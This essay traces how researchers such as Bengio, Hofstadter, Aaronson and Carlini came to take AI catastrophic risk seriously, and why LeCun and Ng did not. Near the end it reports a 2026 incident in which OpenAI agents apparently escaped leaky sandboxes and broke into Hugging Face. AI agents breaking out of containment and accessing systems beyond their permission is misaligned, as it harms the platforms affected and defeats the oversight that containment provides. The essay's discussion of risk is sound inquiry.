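He was also becoming more worried about how people might use existing systems. Language models had learned a great deal about people and society, and Bengio realised that someone with little skill could easily turn a harmless model into a harmful one by giving it different instructions or a little extra training. AutoGPT, a program released that spring, showed how easily someone could turn a chatbot into an agent that pursues goals on the internet. He started reading more about AI safety and concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent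 controllable".

That autumn he told the journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, that he had also come to see that solving the technical problem would not be enough, because somebody could use the same methods to build an unsafe system on purpose. He said a small minority of people want machines that are smarter than humans and have interests of their own.

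By Bengio's own account, the change took several months. TIME also reports that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust, but it describes his reaction on encountering ChatGPT as "visceral", which makes the beginning sound more dramatic than it was. The essay is probably more reliable on this point. Bengio wrote it himself in the same month as the TIME interview, and he is unlikely to have begun by saying that he went looking for mistakes if he had wanted to make his change of mind a good story.

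He also told TIME that he and Hinton had reached similar conclusions "without talking to each other", although the essay credits a talk Hinton gave in May with explaining why digital systems would surpass people. Bengio had signed the letter before that talk.

### What he told reporters in 2015 and 2016

In January 2015, Popular Science published *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better*. The reporter thought the public alarm about superintelligence was getting "dumber". He questioned several researchers, and Bengio had the most to say. The reporter wrote that Bengio responded to Elon Musk's claim that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons by speaking about the present "without slamming the door on the future unknown".

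The article prints in large type, without attribution, the remark that researchers "would be baffled" if they could soon build machines as intelligent as a mouse. The remark is probably Bengio's, since he had used a mouse as a comparison before. University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024) reports that in 2012 he called a mouse's brain infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm and added, "But ask me again in 10 years." ChatGPT came out ten years later, though he is unlikely to have meant the comment as a forecast.

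LeCun's comments from the same period confirm that Bengio thought there was no hurry. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes LeCun as saying that researchers should think about precautions even against a very unlikely AI uprising, but that "as Yoshua [Bengio] wrote, we have quite a bit of time". Bengio's signature on the open letter of January 2015 is not evidence against this, because Bart Selman told Popular Science that the letter was meant to tamp down public hysteria.

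A year later, MIT Technology Review published an interview with Bengio, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016). He said some people were "grossly overestimating" progress in AI, and that he used to think the field should be called artificial stupidity. When Knight asked about the idea that an AI might start improving itself and become hard to control, Bengio answered, "It's not how AI is built these days." He said machines did improve themselves, but very slowly, in narrow ways, and from millions of examples. He thought researchers were "missing something big", because people still had to label enormous numbers of images for computers, whereas humans and animals learn without such help.

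These statements match the essay's account that he found his own systems too weak to fear. One answer also supports his later surprise at ChatGPT, because it described, almost seven years earlier, roughly the ability that impressed him. He told Knight that he would say a machine understood language when a person could give it a paragraph, ask any question about it, and get a reasonable, humanlike answer. "We are still far from that," he said.

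The interview gives less support to the argument that safety work on unknown designs was impractical. Bengio said that current methods would not produce runaway machines, but he didn't say that preparing for future methods was a waste of time. When Knight suggested that it was important to think now about the eventual consequences of AI, Bengio replied, "Absolutely. We ought to be talking about these things."

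He then said that he worried less about computers taking over the world than about misuse, and mentioned military uses, manipulative advertising and job losses. This is hard to reconcile with the essay, where he says he looked away from "the possibility of misuse and catastrophic outcomes". In the following years he campaigned against autonomous weapons and helped start the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI. So he knew that people could abuse AI, but he had apparently not considered misuse on the scale of a nuclear war, or whether scientists should withhold some of their results, an idea that, he writes, "never even crossed my mind".

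### How much he had moved before 2023

The day after the interview appeared, V_V (2016) posted extracts on LessWrong, a web forum where AI risk was a regular subject. In the post, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, V_V grouped Bengio with Ng and LeCun as public sceptics about imminent extinction. A reader called Manfred pointed out that Bengio had thoroughly addressed whether extinction was imminent but had barely discussed whether it might come later.

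David Krueger, a graduate student in Bengio's laboratory, was more encouraged. Compared with the Popular Science article, he commented, the interview was "significant progress". He had spoken to Bengio about the subject several times, "and he has moved on this issue, as have Yann and Andrew", by whom he meant LeCun and Ng. Krueger saw "tremendous progress" in how the machine learning community viewed existential risk, but doubted that it would be fast enough. (He called himself a PhD student in the lab. Bengio told Obsolete that he had supervised Krueger's master's degree and that a colleague, Aaron Courville, supervised the doctorate.)

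Krueger had talked to Bengio in private, and he wrote the comment about six years before ChatGPT, so it wasn't hindsight. It is harder to know what change he saw in Bengio. The published interviews from 2015 and 2016 don't differ much, and some of the apparent progress may be because Knight asked a friendlier question. Krueger also cared a great deal about the risk and had reason to welcome small signs of change. The strongest reason for doubt is that he used the same words about LeCun and Ng, and LeCun was still calling existential fears preposterous years later. A researcher could evidently "move" in Krueger's sense and remain unworried.

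An interview from January 2017 shows how Bengio's views may have shifted. He had just attended a conference in Asilomar, California, on making AI beneficial, and the organisers interviewed him there in *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017). The interviewer suggested that he had not been thinking about AI safety quite as much before the conference. "True," he said, adding that he had not really known the people who worked on it. He said the discussions of safe AI had left a strong impression on him, and he found Russell's technical proposals "pretty inspiring".

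He also signed the conference's list of principles, but had a reservation about the one that said designers of highly autonomous AI should make sure that its goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values". Bengio thought "assured" was too strong, because many human values are innate and machine learning and philosophy might not be able to capture them completely. He would have preferred a promise to do one's best.

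This does not quite match what he later remembered. In the autumn of 2023 he told Obsolete that if someone had asked him ten or even five years earlier whether AI smarter than people would be dangerous, he might have answered that researchers would simply build it to do what people wanted. But in January 2017 he already knew that it might be impossible to make machines share human values perfectly, though he did not treat the remaining gap as a threat. He had also been listening to Russell for at least two years before he read the book.

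His concern did not grow steadily, either. When Ford asked him in 2018 about the warnings from Musk and Hawking, he said, "I'm not concerned about these things", and that it was fine for some people to study them. He considered the scenarios incompatible with how researchers built AI and called them "science fiction as far as I'm concerned". After he changed his mind, he said in a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, that what he was playing with when ChatGPT appeared would have sounded like science fiction a few years earlier.

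Bengio's views did change gradually, but only on particular questions. By 2016 he thought that the risks of AI deserved discussion, by 2017 he doubted that anyone could align AI perfectly, and in 2019 Russell's book made him see that "the problem is not so easy". He still didn't think that the danger concerned his own work. He told Obsolete that when the timeline shortened, it was like "one plus one equals two", because nobody knew how to make such AI safe and it might come in five years. He could change his mind quickly in 2023 because he had already accepted the first point, much as Hinton had when he doubted in 2015 that people could control something cleverer than themselves.

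### What the essay leaves out

In the 2018 interview, Bengio told Ford that fears about superintelligence were perhaps drawing attention away from urgent problems such as killer robots, political advertising and biased data. His essay does not mention this reason for dismissing the risk. By 2023 he no longer accepted that argument. In the FAQ he argues that the same regulations could deal with both kinds of harm.

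He was also less sure about the timeline than he later remembered. When Ford asked for his best guess at when human-level AI would arrive, he refused to give one, saying "It's useless to guess a date because we have no clue." He said only that it would not happen in the next few years and that things might be different in a few decades. "Decades to centuries" may describe what he privately expected, but in 2018 he said he did not know, and not knowing the date is a poor reason to be confident that there is plenty of time.

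His reason for not guessing was a metaphor that he credited to LeCun. Researchers climb a hill, and only near the top do they see the next one, so nobody can tell how many remain. Five years later almost the same image appears in the FAQ, with mountains for hills, and the imaginary sceptic is the one who uses it. Bengio answers "Very true", and then asks what happens if there is no further mountain, or if the billions of dollars going into research get people over it in a few years. He had kept the argument and drawn the opposite conclusion from it. (That he got it from a friend says something about how arguments travelled in the field, but does not show that he accepted it without thinking.)

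Bengio shifted the burden of proof between 2018 and 2023. In 2018 he set the dangerous scenarios aside because they did not fit the science as he understood it. In 2023 he asked whether he could rule them out. The essay illustrates the difference with two physicists considering in 1939 whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi put the chance at 10 percent and thought the conservative thing was to play it down. Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio uses the story to explain how scientists can disagree, but it also fits the change in his own thinking. He has since moved further in Szilard's direction, telling the podcast host Robert Wiblin that "Even a 1% chance of something going really, really bad" was unacceptable to him. By that standard he would have had reason to worry in 2018, when he had no idea what the next few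 decades would bring.

He also had reason to distrust his own sense of how fast AI was moving. He told Ford that the advances in speech recognition, computer vision and machine translation, and the Go program AlphaGo's victories, were "really not expected". In 2014 his laboratory built a system that could write captions for pictures, and a year earlier he would have said that this couldn't be done within a year. Each time, progress came sooner than he had thought, yet he still treated superintelligence as science fiction. ChatGPT surprised him in the same way, and that time he changed his forecast. It may have affected him more because language and reasoning were the abilities he had said AI lacked.

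### Comfort, identity and his children

On 31 May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio says he never said this to anyone. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people in the field, especially those who, like him, had built their careers and identities around bringing something useful to humanity. He wrote the essay partly to correct the headline, which is one reason so much of it is about psychology.

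He had already given a psychological reason that year, on The New Yorker Radio Hour. When Remnick asked why researchers had not foreseen the danger sooner, Bengio first said that their timeline had been too long. He then said, about people in general, that if a person works on something it is "more psychologically comfortable to think that this is good for humanity" than to think that it could be very destructive.

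In the essay, too, Bengio says that he looked the other way, but he explains this mostly in terms of "us". He writes that people want to see themselves as good, that it hurts to think one's work may be destructive, and that human nature makes people brush such thoughts aside. In the autumn he spoke more directly about himself, telling Obsolete that he, like many others, had not really wanted to look in places that were "not comfortable". He also recalled that existential risk "was not a subject" in machine learning when he first heard of it, about ten years earlier. He jokingly estimated that the share of researchers who paid attention to it had since grown from 0.1 percent to 5 percent.

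In April 2024 he told University Affairs that realising one has spent years promoting a potentially harmful technology "is a tough pill to swallow". In the same article he described his past more kindly than in the essay, saying of malicious uses of AI, "Only a few nuts like me were saying we needed to be careful". That is fair for the years after 2015, when he was warning about weapons and manipulation, but it cannot be right about the 1990s, which the article had just been describing, if he spent most of his career not thinking about harmful uses at all. He also said that many people had worried about the risks of AI but kept quiet "for fear of being judged". He did not say he had been one of them, and nothing he said before 2023 suggests he was hiding a serious worry.

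In the TED talk a year later, Bengio told listeners who doubted the danger that he understood, because "I used to have the same thoughts". He again attributed his change of mind to the timeline, but this time he linked the moment of realisation to his grandson and the boy's toys. In the 2023 essay, he mentions his grandson, then 20 months old, later on, when explaining why he can no longer push the thoughts away.

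Bengio gave the strongest version of his explanation in a January 2026 Fortune interview, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026). "Psychologists call it motivated cognition," he said. People do not even let themselves have certain thoughts, he explained, "if they threaten who we think we are". He said he had experienced his own research this way until it "kind of exploded in my face" when he thought about his children and wondered if they had a future.

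The emphasis of Bengio's explanation has changed a good deal since 2023. He said then that he had had an argument for not worrying, that new machines undermined it, and that the emotional difficulty came when he had to accept the consequences. In 2026 he said that his self-image had kept him from thinking about the risks in the first place, until love for his children overcame this. The two accounts can both be partly true, but what he said in the 2010s doesn't fit the idea that he never thought about the risks. He discussed them with Krueger, Knight, Conn and Ford, went to Asilomar, and read Russell's book. His statement in the essay that before 2023 such thoughts "did not have a stronghold on my conscious mind" fits the evidence better.

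The setting may partly explain why the 2026 remark was so forceful. Bengio had been talking about companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good. He was arguing that competition leads their people to see their own work as beneficial. His own past was an example of the same mistake, and describing it vividly would have strengthened his argument. He may also have found it easier to be severe with himself by then. He told Goldman that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had "no notion of how we could fix the problem". By 2026 he was running LawZero, a nonprofit he had founded to build AI without hidden goals, and he was confident that it could be done.

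## Other researchers who changed their minds, and who influenced whom

Bengio attributes his earlier confidence partly to attachment to his own work. This cannot explain that of Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book that drew many young readers into AI. Hofstadter had no career in deep learning to protect and had criticised it for years, but in June 2023 he told a podcast interviewer that its progress terrified him.

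### Why Hofstadter thought it was centuries away

When Hofstadter got to know computers, around 1960, he found them extraordinarily rigid, since one typing error could ruin a program. He saw AI as the art of making rigid systems behave fluidly, and he expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near a human mind. He never doubted that it was possible in principle, but he said it was "so far away, I wasn't worried about it".

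Over the following decades, machines beat the world chess champion and then some of the best Go players, and later translated between languages and wrote poetry, all of which Hofstadter had thought beyond them. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) quotes him as saying that his belief systems were collapsing and that the human race seemed about to be "eclipsed and left in the dust". Part of him thought this would happen in five years, part of him thought 20, and part of him had no idea. He didn't know whether the machines would destroy humanity, but he found it conceivable. Even if they didn't, he expected people to understand them no better than cockroaches understand people.

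The design of language models surprised him too. They are feed-forward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output and never loop back, and he had not believed that deep thinking could come from such a network. (There is a kind of loop, since each word a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one.) In a 2002 essay he had said he did not expect full human intelligence to emerge from something "far simpler, architecturally speaking, than a human brain". Hinton had assumed much the same until PaLM explained his joke.

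Hofstadter had spent much of his career studying analogy, which he considers the core of thinking. A person who hears an excuse and thinks "sour grapes", for example, has seen the essence of a situation. In July 2023 Hofstadter told the New York Times columnist David Brooks that AI could not reliably do this two years earlier but was now doing it all the time. He was judging the new systems by his own theory of intelligence, much as Bengio had when he tested ChatGPT for deliberate reasoning.

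### The meeting at Google in 2014

In May 2014, nine years before the podcast, Hofstadter told about 20 of Google's AI engineers, "I am terrified. Terrified." Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a computer scientist who had recently joined the company, had invited him to talk to them. Before he spoke, several of the engineers said that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had inspired their careers. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher who had written her doctorate under Hofstadter, attended the meeting and described it in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*.

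Hofstadter said chess had given him his first doubts. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had guessed that any program that could beat every human at chess would be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. Hofstadter told the engineers he had been "dead wrong".

Music upset him more. A program called EMI composed pieces in the styles of famous composers, and Hofstadter tried it out on an audience at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York. A pianist played two mazurkas, a little-known one by Chopin and one by EMI. Many of the music faculty thought EMI's was the real Chopin.

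Mitchell concluded that Hofstadter mainly feared that creativity and emotion would turn out to be easy to produce, more than he feared machines becoming too clever or too malicious. If a small chip could trivialise a mind like Chopin's, he told her, it "would destroy my sense of what humanity is about". This fear is about the worth of human beings, and it could come true even if AI killed no one and people stayed in control of it.

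Her interpretation seems a little too narrow, however, because Hofstadter also talked about the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom Google had hired. Kurzweil predicts that AI will learn to improve itself and quickly surpass human intelligence. Hofstadter was very sceptical, but worried that Kurzweil might be wrong only about the dates, in which case "we will be superseded". He did not want his children left in the dust, a phrase he used again in 2023. Mitchell took these quotations from her interview with him after the meeting, and she says they match what he told the engineers. Her book came out three years before ChatGPT, so she could not have adjusted the story to fit his later interview.

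Between 2014 and 2023, then, he mainly changed his mind about how likely it was. At Google he doubted Kurzweil but feared that Kurzweil might be right. By 2023 he thought it was happening. He still had the older fear, since he also told the podcast interviewer that the machines made him feel inferior. His remark that he once was not worried seems to refer to the decades before about 2000. He organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000, and he said in the podcast that certain systems had given him pause "maybe 20 years ago".

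### A fear that his articles did not convey

In his articles, Hofstadter came across as a confident sceptic. In one he listed absurd questions that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model released in 2020, had answered foolishly, and concluded that there were no concepts behind its answers. Even after the podcast, he published an article in The Atlantic about a text in which GPT-4, writing as Hofstadter, explained why he had written his famous book. He called the text "a travesty from top to bottom", as The Decoder reported, and said he was baffled that so many insightful friends of his wanted such systems to think for them. The article gave readers only his criticism of AI and not his fear of it. He could hold both views without contradiction, because a machine that writes badly today may still be improving at a frightening rate.

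His case shows that publications can be an unreliable way to count the sceptics of the 2010s. He didn't entirely hide his doubts, though. He had spoken openly to a room full of people, most of them strangers, and had held conferences on the subject. Few people outside his circle heard about it, and those who did were not necessarily impressed.

Mitchell thought the engineers looked mystified, even embarrassed, and she writes that to them none of it was frightening or new. Several predicted that human-level AI would arrive within 30 years, or by about 2044. Hinton has said he was calm because he expected it to take much longer, but these engineers were calm even though they expected it sooner. They were a small group at one company, but their reaction suggests that long timelines alone cannot explain why people in the field did not worry. Mitchell, like Hinton, was unworried because she thought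 human-level AI was a long way off, at least a century.

### Scott Aaronson, who wanted something to work on

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who works mainly on quantum computing, changed his mind before ChatGPT existed. He had known of the argument for AI risk since about 2005 through Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has warned for more than 20 years that AI may kill everyone. In his June 2022 blog post *OpenAI!*, Aaronson announced that he would spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. He said that GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 had made worrying about human-level AI seem more like prudence than science fiction.

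Until then Aaronson had stayed away from the subject. Even if he agreed that the danger was enormous, he used to ask, "what on earth do you want me to do about it today?" He explained his reasoning that November in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He thinks a science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory to make progress. Quantum computing had a theory long before it had useful machines, but AI safety seemed to have neither experiments nor a theory. Its researchers therefore had no way to find out when they had gone wrong, and he feared they would end up working on whatever their leaders called important. Once GPT-3 existed, they could test safety methods on it.

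This objection is more considered than one based on a long timeline, and it would apply even if the danger were close. But it is weakened by the fact that Aaronson also credits his new optimism to the beginnings of a mathematical theory. People like his former student Paul Christiano could lay the foundations for that theory only because they started work without waiting for one.

Aaronson also had a long timeline. In a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in 2009, he said that human-level AI might plausibly be thousands of years away. When people ridiculed him for it online in December 2023, he replied in *On being wrong about AI* that he had meant to express radical uncertainty. He now thinks his mistake was to demand proof from those who predicted dramatic change but not from those who expected things to stay much the same. Bengio made the same mistake in 2018 when he said "we have no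 clue".

In the same post, Aaronson recalls thinking in 2014 that someone could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts were not trying this, and "figured there was probably some good reason that I didn't know". He set aside a sound idea because better-placed people were not acting on it, which is how an information cascade works at the level of one person. His idea was about what machines could do, but beliefs about that did a great deal to shape beliefs about whether they were dangerous.

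Aaronson is also the most direct about his concern for his reputation. Days after announcing the OpenAI job, he added to the post that he would "plead guilty" to waiting until he could point to GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 to justify the topic to anyone who might criticise him. He thought he had good reasons to wait, since hardly any research programme has succeeded for decades against the opposition of mainstream science. But he admitted "the possibility of self-serving bias".

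Aaronson was less ready to accept a similar charge the following spring. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he asked whether he was "too much of an academic conformist" to share his friends' gloomier predictions. He answered that he had blogged about things much more likely to get him into trouble, and that even Henry Kissinger was now writing about the danger in the Wall Street Journal. This is a fair defence of his views in 2023, but it does little to show that conformity didn't shape his views in 2009, when no elder statesman was writing about AI ending the world.

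He once gave only about a 2 percent chance that a superintelligent AI would destroy humanity in the classic way, by pursuing some badly chosen goal. He puts the chance of a catastrophe in which AI plays some part much higher. He joked that he had calculated the 2 percent as the geometric mean of the roughly 50 percent that his friends who worry about AI consider sane and the roughly 0.1 percent that all his other friends do. The geometric mean of those two figures is about 2.2 percent.

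At the end of the December post, he asked his readers whether they had seen the boom coming in 2010. Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, replied, "Of course not." He explained that researchers thought they understood learning theory fairly well, and that it implied no method could bring such progress in the foreseeable future. Belkin did not discuss existential risk, so he isn't an example of someone who changed his mind about it, but his answer shows where some long timelines came from. Researchers who had learned the same theory could all make the same mistake without copying one another's conclusions.

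### Nicholas Carlini, who judged the model in front of him

Nicholas Carlini studies how to attack machine learning systems. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) makes a case for concern, addressed to himself five years earlier, when he was not worried. He says that in 2019, at a dinner in San Francisco, he first came across a serious version of the idea that advanced models might lead to bad outcomes. OpenAI had invited researchers to discuss the implications of GPT-2. Carlini went as Google's representative because he thought OpenAI's caution was unreasonable and wanted to argue against it.

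GPT-2 did no harm, so he won the argument, but he now thinks he was "right for the wrong reasons". The model was harmless only because it was incompetent. His opponents had been talking about what later models might do, and he had responded by judging only GPT-2. Bengio similarly admitted in writing that his laboratory's systems were too weak to feel like a threat.

In a companion essay, *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini writes, "I was wrong. I have changed my mind." He recreates his old attitude to a model with 540 billion parameters that could explain jokes, which he found cute but wanted to hear about "when it can do something useful". The model must be PaLM, whose ability to explain jokes shocked Hinton because it overturned his prediction. Carlini had made no such prediction, so he could easily dismiss it.

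He is only partly converted on existential risk. He worries most about fraud, mass surveillance and unemployment, which he considers likelier than what he calls "Doom", but he now places Doom on the same spectrum as these and no longer treats it as a separate fantasy. He wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and starting at Anthropic, which talks a good deal about the dangers of AI. His opinion therefore suited his employer in 2019 and his next employer in 2025, though he may have chosen Anthropic because he had become worried.

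### The stated reasons

| Researcher | Long timeline | Surprise at language models | Not having considered it | Social or career pressure | Reluctance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 30 to 50 years or longer | PaLM explained his joke | "Kind of ignored" it | Self-censorship in companies, as a general remark | Not given |
| Bengio | Decades to centuries | ChatGPT, then GPT-4 | Paid too little attention to loss of control | Others feared being judged | Looked the other way |
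| Hofstadter | Hundreds of years | Language models handled analogies | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Aaronson | Possibly thousands of years | GPT-3 | Not given; knew the argument from about 2005 | Waited until he could defend the topic to critics | Possible self-serving bias |
| Carlini | Not given | Dismissed PaLM, then said he was wrong | Met no serious version before 2019 | Not given | Not given |

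Nearly all of these researchers say they had thought advanced AI was far off, and so were surprised by how quickly it progressed. Their surprise explains why they changed their minds, but only indirectly why they had been calm before. Fewer give reasons that reflect badly on themselves. Only Aaronson says that he himself held back because of what critics might think.

The five categories also leave out Aaronson's main reason, that nobody could do anything useful yet. Ng gave this reason in 2015, and Bengio gave a version of it in his essay.

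### Reacting to machines and reacting to people

Bengio is the best-documented case of a researcher who changed his mind being influenced by another who had. He credits Hinton's May 2023 talk at Cambridge with explaining why AI that uses only the principles of human intelligence would automatically be superhuman. The argument is based on the advantages of digital hardware, so Bengio could check it himself, and it added to a worry he already had.

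That spring Yudkowsky gave a TED talk and wrote in Time that governments should be willing to use force to stop the development of dangerous AI. Hinton told an interviewer that he had listened to Yudkowsky "thinking he was going to be crazy" and had decided that he was not crazy at all, although he found talk of bombing data centres unhelpful. Hinton attributes his own change of mind to PaLM and to how digital networks learn, and nothing suggests that Yudkowsky caused it. Hinton's expectation that Yudkowsky would be crazy most likely came from Yudkowsky's reputation. If other researchers expected the same, they had a reason not to listen to him.

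Hofstadter, in turn, had seen an interview with Hinton, whom he described in the podcast as probably the most central person in developing these systems. He recalled Hinton saying that part of him regretted his life's work, and that AI might be as important as the wheel. Hinton told Lazarus that he had no real regrets, so Hofstadter had heard a more dramatic version. Hofstadter had already expressed his fear at Google in 2014, so Hinton cannot have caused it, but he may well have made it easier for Hofstadter to express it again to a wider audience.

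In two cases, a student influenced a teacher. Aaronson had taught Christiano as an undergraduate at MIT, and he wrote in *OpenAI!* that he was now following in his student's footsteps. Jan Leike, who worked on safety at OpenAI, offered Aaronson the chance to do so after reading an exchange on his blog. Bengio ends his essay by thanking, among others, his former student David Krueger, who had been raising AI risk with him since at least 2016.

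These researchers don't appear to have simply followed Hinton. Aaronson changed his mind during the pandemic, Hofstadter's fears go back to the 1990s, and Bengio signed the pause letter a month before Hinton left Google. Each also names a particular thing that a machine did and compares it with what he had expected. People who were merely following Hinton would more likely have repeated his reasons. But this evidence comes mostly from the researchers themselves, and scientists would rather credit the facts than a colleague for changing their minds.

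It is hard to tell whether these researchers' public statements were reactions to machines or to other people, because a new machine can make a subject respectable as well as give people a reason to believe in it. Aaronson had waited for something to show his critics, and GPT-3 gave him both that and new evidence. After Hinton spoke out, everyone who agreed with him could also cite a distinguished name.

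Following someone can also be reasonable, since a good track record is a kind of evidence. In a comment under Aaronson's December post, Peter Norvig wrote that he had long thought Kurzweil's predictions wildly optimistic and poorly argued, but that many had come true, "certainly better than my predictions". He therefore trusted Kurzweil's forecasts more than his own, even though he still found the reasoning weak.

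Hofstadter's fear shook Brooks, who is not a researcher, although using chatbots had not. Brooks had used the same ones as everyone else and thought they merely piggybacked on human thought. When technology executives predicted human-level AI, he used to tell himself that they did not understand the mind. Hofstadter did understand it, and Brooks wrote that he now held his old view "a lot less fervently than I did last week". Mitchell had known Hofstadter for decades and had heard the same fear in person. After the Google meeting she asked herself whether she had underestimated AI, but she had her own reasons to keep doubting that human-level AI was near, and her respect for Hofstadter was evidently not enough to overcome them.

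### LeCun and Ng, who did not change

Yann LeCun has left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), an interview published on 1 October, reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also isn't concerned about recent incidents in which AI agents went beyond their limits, including one in July when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He says the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". In his view, the sandboxes, the isolated computer environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed, and better engineering would have prevented the trouble. He also says people who work on AI safety usually have "an agenda to push".

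LeCun's description of the July incident comes close to the danger he rejects, a machine with badly specified objectives. Unlike the people who worry about that danger, he expects that engineers will always be able to contain such a machine, and the incident is at best mixed evidence for that.

Eleven days later he gave further reasons in Seoul. According to a Korean news report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity. He argued that outside mathematics and software, they only reproduce knowledge that people have already gathered. He also said that they don't understand the physical world well, and that machines that do will need a new design. He expects gradual progress in many fields, so he thinks no all-powerful AI can suddenly appear. The exception he makes for software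 is a large one, because the agents got into Hugging Face through software.

In his latest comments, on Bloomberg TV on 17 September 2026, Andrew Ng called warnings of human extinction from AI "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). He believes the industry promotes them for publicity and to influence regulation. He made the same accusation to a US Senate forum in December 2023, when he put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about one in 10 million over a century. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent within 30 years is at least a million times higher.

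In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2025 letter in his newsletter The Batch, Ng tried to explain why people who know the technology warn of AI doom. Among other motives, he said that some companies want regulators to burden their competitors and that some entrepreneurs use the supposed dangers to attract investors. Some companies may well behave this way, but these motives are a poor explanation for the views of Hinton, who gave up his job at Google, or Hofstadter, who has nothing to sell.

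Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, rejects the prospect of imminent extinction but still thinks AI is dangerous. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he argues that AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks, and that the constant talk of extinction has made matters worse. He has long criticised the claims of AI companies, so he can hardly be taking this view to promote the industry.

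LeCun very probably had his own reasons for dismissing the risk, whether or not they were good ones. If he and Ng had dismissed it only because respected colleagues did, they would probably have wavered in 2023, when several of the most respected ones changed their minds within months. In 2015 LeCun cited Bengio to support his view that there was plenty of time, and he is no more worried now that Bengio disagrees.

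It would be rash to assume the same of everyone who once agreed with LeCun and Ng, who were among the people other researchers followed. A researcher who had gone along with them could have changed sides quietly in 2023, or said nothing, and would not be giving interviews about it now. LeCun and Ng had also scoffed publicly at fears about AI for years, which makes a reversal embarrassing, and they still have plenty of allies.

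LeCun still argues, as he did in the 2010s, that machines do what people design them to do and that existing ones lack something essential. Ng's 2015 argument relied on machine translation being bad, and it has lost its force because machines now translate well. By 2026 he was talking about the motives of people who warn about AI risk.

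## The case that the dismissals were independent judgments

LeCun and Ng kept their view after colleagues they respected had given it up, so they had probably formed it independently. The same may be true of those who changed their minds. On this account, researchers in the 2010s saw how little their own machines could do and concluded for themselves that human-level AI was a long way off. When the machines improved, some of them reconsidered.

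### Common evidence and common deference

Experts may agree because they all looked at the same evidence or because they all deferred to the same few people. Either way, nearly everyone in the field gives the same answer, so their agreement alone is not enough to tell which happened.

Researchers in 2015 could all see plenty of the same evidence of AI's limits. Khatchadourian wrote that AI systems could "barely guide robots to open doors". At the Royal Society meeting where Khatchadourian overheard Hinton, Demis Hassabis was frank that DeepMind's game-playing system failed hopelessly when a task called for long-range planning, knowledge of the world or waiting for a reward, even if a five-year-old might manage it. Hassabis expected AI to become very powerful and had insisted on an ethics board, so he was hardly playing down his systems to reassure people.

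Gary Marcus is a better test, because he was a critic of deep learning with no reason to defer to its leaders. In *Deep Learning* (2018) he pointed out that a network often has to deal with cases unlike any it has seen, since nobody has infinite data. He concluded that deep learning could not be a general solution to AI, and listed ten challenges that it faced. In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), their Turing Award lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton made some of the same complaints about their own method. They wrote that it needed far more labelled data or practice than people do, and coped badly when new cases differed from the training examples. They also thought that its use for deliberate, step-by-step reasoning was "still in its infancy". Neither side is likely to have taken its opinion from the other, and both could see these faults because the systems really had them.

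Researchers also disagreed about dates. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that AI was "eons away" and that it was ridiculous to discuss its dangers so early. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, gave a 25 percent chance that AI would arrive by 2030 and a 10 percent chance that it never would. If researchers had been repeating a leader's forecast, their dates would probably have been closer together. This is only modest evidence, though, since a person can adopt someone else's conclusion that there is nothing to worry about yet and still choose their own date.

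People can even make the same mistake without any contact, because each could pick it up from their own struggles to get programs working. Irpan (2020), in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, describes a hypothesis, from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that researchers notice how hard it is to get anything working with their present tools, assume that it will stay that hard, and forget that the tools will improve. Irpan, who works on machine learning for robots, decided that he had not allowed for this properly and took a few years off his forecast.

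### A record of defying the field

Hinton and Bengio had also shown that they could hold an unpopular opinion for a long time. Lazarus notes that Hinton kept working on neural networks in the 1970s and 1980s, when the industry had largely abandoned them. Bengio began graduate school in 1985. When the host of ACM ByteCast (2024) asked what his peer group had been like, he answered, "It was empty." His supervisor wasn't really interested in neural networks, nor was anyone else at his university, and he knew of only a handful of people in the world who were.

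In MIT Technology Review's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020), the interviewer asked Hinton for his most contrarian view, and he said that his contrarian views kept becoming mainstream about five years later. Someone who has put up with decades of disagreement and then won the argument has little reason to adopt an opinion to fit in.

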